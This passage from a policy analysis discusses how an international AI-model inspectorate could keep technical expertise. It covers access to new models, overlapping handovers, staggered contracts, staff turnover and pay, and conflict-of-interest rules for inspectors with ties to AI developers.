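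An inspectorate could also slow the loss of technical knowledge by securing access to the newest models for its staff. A nuclear inspector leaves the laboratory to join the IAEA, but a model tester with early access and enough computing power keeps working with the technology. The AI Office was due to gain mandatory access to models, where necessary, in August 2026. A similar power in a treaty would help maintain staff expertise as well as support enforcement, because inspectors who saw models only after release would always be slightly behind.

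### Handovers and staggered contracts

Overlapping handovers help most when service is short. If a new evaluator works beside her predecessor for three months, she might learn what would otherwise take six months. In a fast-moving field (d = 0.5) with a three-year limit, this would raise her average usefulness from 0.20 to 0.27, or to 0.23 if both people did no other work during the overlap. In a slow-moving field (d = 0.05) with a seven-year limit, the same overlap would raise usefulness from 0.59 to 0.65, but the lost work would cancel most of the gain.

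The AI Office has hired slowly, so for successors to arrive in time, an inspectorate would need a list of vetted candidates and permission to exceed its number of posts for a few months. Its staff should keep records as they work, as the IAEA's Iraq team did, including which tests failed and why staff abandoned them.

A new inspectorate could also lose many people at once, as the OPCW did in 2023. If it hired 60 specialists on three-year contracts when it was founded, all 60 contracts would end together. Giving 20 of them two years, 20 three years and 20 four years would spread out the departures without changing the average length of service.

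### Specialists who leave before the limit

A limit on how long inspectors can serve has no effect on those who leave before reaching it. If a fifth of an inspectorate's specialists resigned each year, only 51 of every 100 recruits would remain after three years and 21 after seven. If 30 per cent resigned each year, 34 would remain after three years and eight after seven. Turnover this high seems plausible, because technical staff at the top AI companies can earn seven-figure pay packages, while the AI Office was offering $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025.

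The choice of limit still matters, because the 21 people still there after seven years have chosen public service despite better offers and hold most of the inspectorate's institutional memory. A strict limit would remove them, which would do the most harm to an inspectorate that already loses many of its staff. The inspectorate can avoid this by offering core posts well before the limit, perhaps in a specialist's second year, so that those who want to stay do not start looking elsewhere.

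Higher pay would also help, but only up to a point. AISI's allowances show that a government can depart from its normal pay scales for scarce skills. An international body could do the same if its member states agreed, but it would still pay far less than the companies. It should therefore plan for most specialists to leave after a few years and spend its retention money mainly on core staff.

### Ties to AI developers

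Short service and placements both lead more people to move between the inspectorate and developers. A specialist who hopes to work for a developer next year may hesitate to embarrass it. She may also know its rivals' secrets, since she sees what each company is about to launch when she tests unreleased models. The superintelligence treaty draft would require its agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets, but former inspectors would still remember what they had seen.

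Excluding everyone with industry ties would leave few qualified people. AISI's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the institute shares its findings with those companies. Existing bodies manage conflicts of interest through rules on individuals. CAISI's specialists must file a confidential financial disclosure every year, and the AI Office applies conflict-of-interest rules to its contract posts. An international inspectorate should go further and require staff to sell any shares in AI developers, because a single finding could change their value.

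It could also bar inspectors from testing their former employers' models. If 12 specialists came in equal numbers from three developers, eight could test each company's models. If ten of the 12 came from the same developer, only two could test its models. The inspectorate would therefore have to watch the mix of former employers as closely as the mix of nationalities.

Governments may distrust an inspector's ties to a former employer even when the inspector has done nothing wrong. Some US officials thought the White House had removed Burns because of its feud with Anthropic, his former employer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. An international inspector would face this suspicion from several governments. China could object to a former employee of an American company examining a Chinese rival's unreleased model, and the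 United States could object in the reverse case.

A ban on joining a developer for a year after leaving would reduce the conflict, but at d = 0.5 a specialist who did no technical work in that year would lose 39 per cent of her current technical knowledge. Many good candidates would refuse these terms unless the inspectorate paid them for the year. It would be cheaper to withdraw her access to unreleased models six months before her contract ends and have her spend that time training her successor and documenting her methods. By the time she joined a company, most of the secrets she knew would concern models that its rivals had already released.
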